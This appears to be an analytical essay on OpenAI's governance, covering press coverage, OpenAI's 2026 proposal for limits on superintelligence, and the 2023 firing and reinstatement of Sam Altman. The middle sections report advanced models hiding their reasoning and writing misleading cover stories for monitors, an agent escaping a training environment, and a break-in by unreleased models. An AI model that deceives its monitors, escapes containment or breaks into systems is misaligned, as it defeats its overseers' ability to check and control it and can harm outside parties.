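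A writer who needs a company's cooperation, or likes the people who work there, may go easy on it. Levy's record is mixed on this point. In the 1990s he wrote a Newsweek column, "Dead Men Walking", predicting that the internet would put an end to online services such as AOL. AOL's co-founder Steve Case hated the column but kept giving Levy interviews. Levy also devoted a large part of his Google book to the company's venture in China, which he regarded as its moral test.

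The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called the OpenAI story "wonderful" in an independent response. The first-hand testimony about the origins of GPT impressed the newsletter's writer most. The story described Alec Radford's long effort to build a model that could generate language, and how quickly Sutskever saw the value of the transformer, the neural network design used in the GPT models. An outsider could not have reconstructed those experiences from published papers.

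The newsletter's writer also concluded that OpenAI's researchers "really live in a bubble". The writer thought they had been through something so intense together that outside criticism could hardly reach them, and that this partly explained why OpenAI had broken earlier commitments but did not excuse it.

The newsletter's admiring response suggests that Levy's access may have had a drawback. When people recall succeeding against the odds, readers can easily absorb their confidence. But someone who was right about language models in 2017 could still be wrong about whether superintelligence will be safe. One newsletter is weak evidence of how the story affected other readers, however, and Levy needed to be inside the building to make his unflattering aside about the researchers' priorities. Despite all his time with Altman, he got only vague answers about the definition of AGI, perhaps because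 Altman had no better ones.

The Atlantic and New York magazine also profiled Altman in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he told New York he sympathized with the idea that something like OpenAI is "supposed to be a government project". This comes close to conceding Levy's point about unilateral decisions, since a government project would at least be accountable to voters. Fortune's own coverage changed during the year. In January, the headline of its profile *The inside story of ChatGPT* was about "the world's hottest technology" and Microsoft's billions. By September, the magazine was presenting Altman as the man asking for guardrails on his own industry.

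### From gradual release to agreed limits

Part of the structure that OpenAI described in 2023 no longer exists. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over the company's restructuring, reports that the nonprofit used to hold about 2% of the equity, plus the right to all profits above the cap. It now has a 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, and a warrant of unspecified value, but no claim to above-cap profits. The charter remains in place, including the promise to stop competing and assist a rival.

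OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Its filings for 2016 and 2017 included helping the world build safe AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who points out that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now mentions safety explicitly, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Levy had watched something similar happen at Google, whose founders once declared that it was not a conventional company. He told Modern CTO that, a decade after his book, Google had become much more conventional.

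OpenAI's interest in slowing down has grown more specific over the same period. The 2023 essay suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. *AI progress and recommendations* raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down to study systems that were close to improving themselves. In *Our principles*, OpenAI anticipates periods when it will have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems before going further. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a company that wanted somebody to intervene.

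On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

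They suggested perplexity as a common yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the words that came next. A score of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better.

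A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily easy to monitor, though. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they carry out plans or hide their reasoning, particularly if one had much more training by trial and error. The score might be a rough measure of a model's capability, but not of whether anyone can control it.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a moving limit can still constrain laboratories if somebody enforces it, but so far nobody has that job. The proposal goes further than OpenAI's 2023 position in one respect. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future,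 and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a competitive disadvantage, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show what share of staff agree. But these employees have direct knowledge of the models, and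 their concerns are relevant to nearly every step of OpenAI's 2023 procedure.

Testing is less informative if models can detect monitoring. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would deprive the public of the gradual experience with AI that OpenAI had promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

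OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Each company would still make that decision itself. Several employees told Mills that their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits ahead of safety.

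## The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit board could overrule the company's commercial interests. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Five days later he was back as CEO, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

### From Friday to Tuesday

- Friday 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with it and had lost confidence in him. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported that Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, broke the news on a video call at noon. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
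- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) relayed a report by The Verge that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and then wavered. It also relayed a Forbes report that some investors hoped to team up with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power.
- Sunday 19 November: Talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
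- Monday 20 November: Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever apologised and signed it too.
- Tuesday 21 November: OpenAI agreed to take Altman and Brockman back, though not as directors. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

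### Why the board could fire him and why it lost

Investors had put billions into OpenAI but had no votes on the nonprofit's board. The independent directors held no equity. Their duty was to the mission, so a fall in the company's value was not in itself a reason to keep Altman.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March, and by November the board was down to six people: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning, so Sutskever and the three independent directors could outvote Altman and Brockman.

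But the directors controlled only a legal entity. OpenAI also needed its researchers, Microsoft's computers and continued funding, all of which could go elsewhere. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported that the letter's signers had assurances from Microsoft, which made their threat to leave credible. Employees also had a financial motive. RTÉ's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* reported fears for a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

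The board made things worse by refusing to explain itself. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the firing or resign, and said they would otherwise quit. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, argued that Altman was so popular that the board would have lost even with a good explanation. Murati's behaviour supports this, since she wanted Altman to stay even though she had given Sutskever much of the evidence against him.

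Toner told the executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Her statement appalled the staff, who quoted it in their letter, but it fits the charter, which put the mission ahead of the company. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. Fortune (2026) reported from his later testimony that he backed Altman's return to save the company.

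The board also had a practical reason to give in. If Altman and nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work there with no nonprofit above them. Destroying OpenAI, even if the charter allowed it, would have been a poor way to make AI safer.

### A dispute over safety and speed

During the crisis, a common theory was that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down. Sutskever told staff on Saturday that the firing was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and some took this to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm to the public. Willison (2023) thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the theory.

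A more dramatic account of the firing was that the board had been alarmed by the reported success of Q*, a research project, at basic mathematics. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) notes that several sources soon cast doubt on this account.

OpenAI's managers denied that safety was the reason for the firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed "a breakdown in communication". Shear wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising the company's models. Both men were trying to hold the company together, so they had reason to reassure people. Even so, a board determined to slow down is unlikely to have chosen Shear on those terms.

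The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI reported that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached that conclusion.

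Safety comes up in the later evidence mostly because the directors thought Altman had misled them about it. According to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

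These examples make WilmerHale's distinction between safety and trust less clear. The directors could have been content with the pace of development and still concluded that they had no reliable way to judge whether a model was safe to release.

### A loss of trust in Altman

From the start, the board's official reason for firing Altman was dishonesty, but it gave the public no example that week. There is now a good deal of evidence, most of which became public later.

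Toner gave the first long account in May 2024. As Fortune (2024) reported, she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. Altman maintained that he didn't benefit personally from the $175 million fund.

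Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's purpose, and the court heard from most of the people involved in the firing. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the memo was 52 pages long and that Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

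Murati similarly testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Altman rejected all this. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board.

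Some of the evidence against Altman is weaker than it looks. In the deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had relied on her account of what other executives thought without asking them, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore not independent sources. The ChatGPT example is also debatable, because OpenAI reportedly treated the launch as a low-key research preview, and developers already had access to the underlying model. But Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

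Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, which gives them a possible motive to harm a competitor. But Sutskever told the court that he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. His testimony is more credible because damaging OpenAI's chief executive went against his own financial interest.

WilmerHale found that the board's original statement accurately gave its reasons for firing Altman, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Although these findings do not establish whether Altman lied, they mean that the directors sincerely distrusted him and were entitled to fire him, but could reasonably have kept him.

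The trial did not either. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Still, several senior people who worked closely with Altman have described the same behaviour, two of them under oath about their own dealings with him. Distrust is therefore the best-supported explanation of why the board acted.

### A struggle for control

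Willison, summarising a New York Times article, wrote that the directors had argued for over a year about matters including who should replace departing board members. According to the same article, researchers who later founded Anthropic had tried in 2021 to get the board to push Altman out.

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. Altman reportedly tried to remove her from the board. Her removal would have cut the majority against him and Brockman to three to two, and one friendly appointment would then have tied the board. The directors who distrusted Altman therefore had a reason to act soon.

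Altman's attempt to remove Toner was probably not the directors' original reason for firing him. Toner said that they were already seriously discussing it when he made the attempt, and Sutskever's doubts about him were much older. The four directors were also unlikely allies, as Sutskever testified in the deposition that he had thought Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported her removal.

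But control and honesty are hard to separate here, because one complaint was that Altman resisted supervision. Toner testified that the "pattern of behavior" behind the firing included "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman heard of their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Fear of being outmanoeuvred helps explain why the board acted secretly and quickly, but the secrecy then lost the board the support of its own staff.

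After the firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and Toner has publicly disputed his recollection that the other directors supported it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Both points count against citing the discussion as evidence of a power struggle in which the board favoured a rival.

### Cautious people against fast ones

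The crisis came at the end of a year of warnings about extinction, and could easily be read as a contest between people who feared AI and people who wanted to build it quickly. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and was an early funder of research on AI's long-term risks. CJR contrasted Toner's caution with Altman's haste, and concluded that supporters of acceleration "appear to have won the day". It quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it."

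Evans may have been right about the effect. The directors most associated with caution lost their seats, and Altman returned under a board that his opponents no longer controlled. But the story doesn't explain the cause well. Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, and she complained about how he managed people. All but 23 employees had signed the letter by Monday night, so many cautious people wanted Altman back, unless OpenAI employed almost none.

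The supposed champions of speed don't fit that label much better. Altman had signed the extinction statement six months before he was fired. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned in support of Altman on the day of the firing, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026. His views may have changed in between, but loyalty to Altman wasn't a reliable sign of indifference to the danger in either year.

The story also leaves out the ordinary problem of supervising a chief executive. Even a board that didn't care about extinction would need accurate information about product launches, conflicts of interest and safety checks. Platformer made a related point about Altman's outside projects, which included raising money for a company to make AI chips. Such a company could speed up AI development while Altman was running a nonprofit's project to develop it carefully. At the trial, Musk's lawyers highlighted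 OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### Wired and the staff letter

Other outlets credited Wired with early reporting on the revolt. The Jersey Evening Post attributed its story about the staff letter to Wired when around 500 people had signed. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* described the letter as "posted on Wired", while RTÉ credited both Wired and the Wall Street Journal. Wired was probably not first, since CBS News reported that the technology journalist Kara Swisher was the first to post the letter online. These credits show that Wired covered the revolt promptly, but they don't show how it explained the firing.

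Steven Levy discussed the crisis on 22 November in *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an episode of Front Burner, a podcast from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The episode's subtitle was "did profit and safety collide?", and the CBC's description called the directors "a board tasked with keeping AI in check". The CBC thus presented the crisis as a conflict between safety and profit, but its wording is not evidence of Levy's own view.
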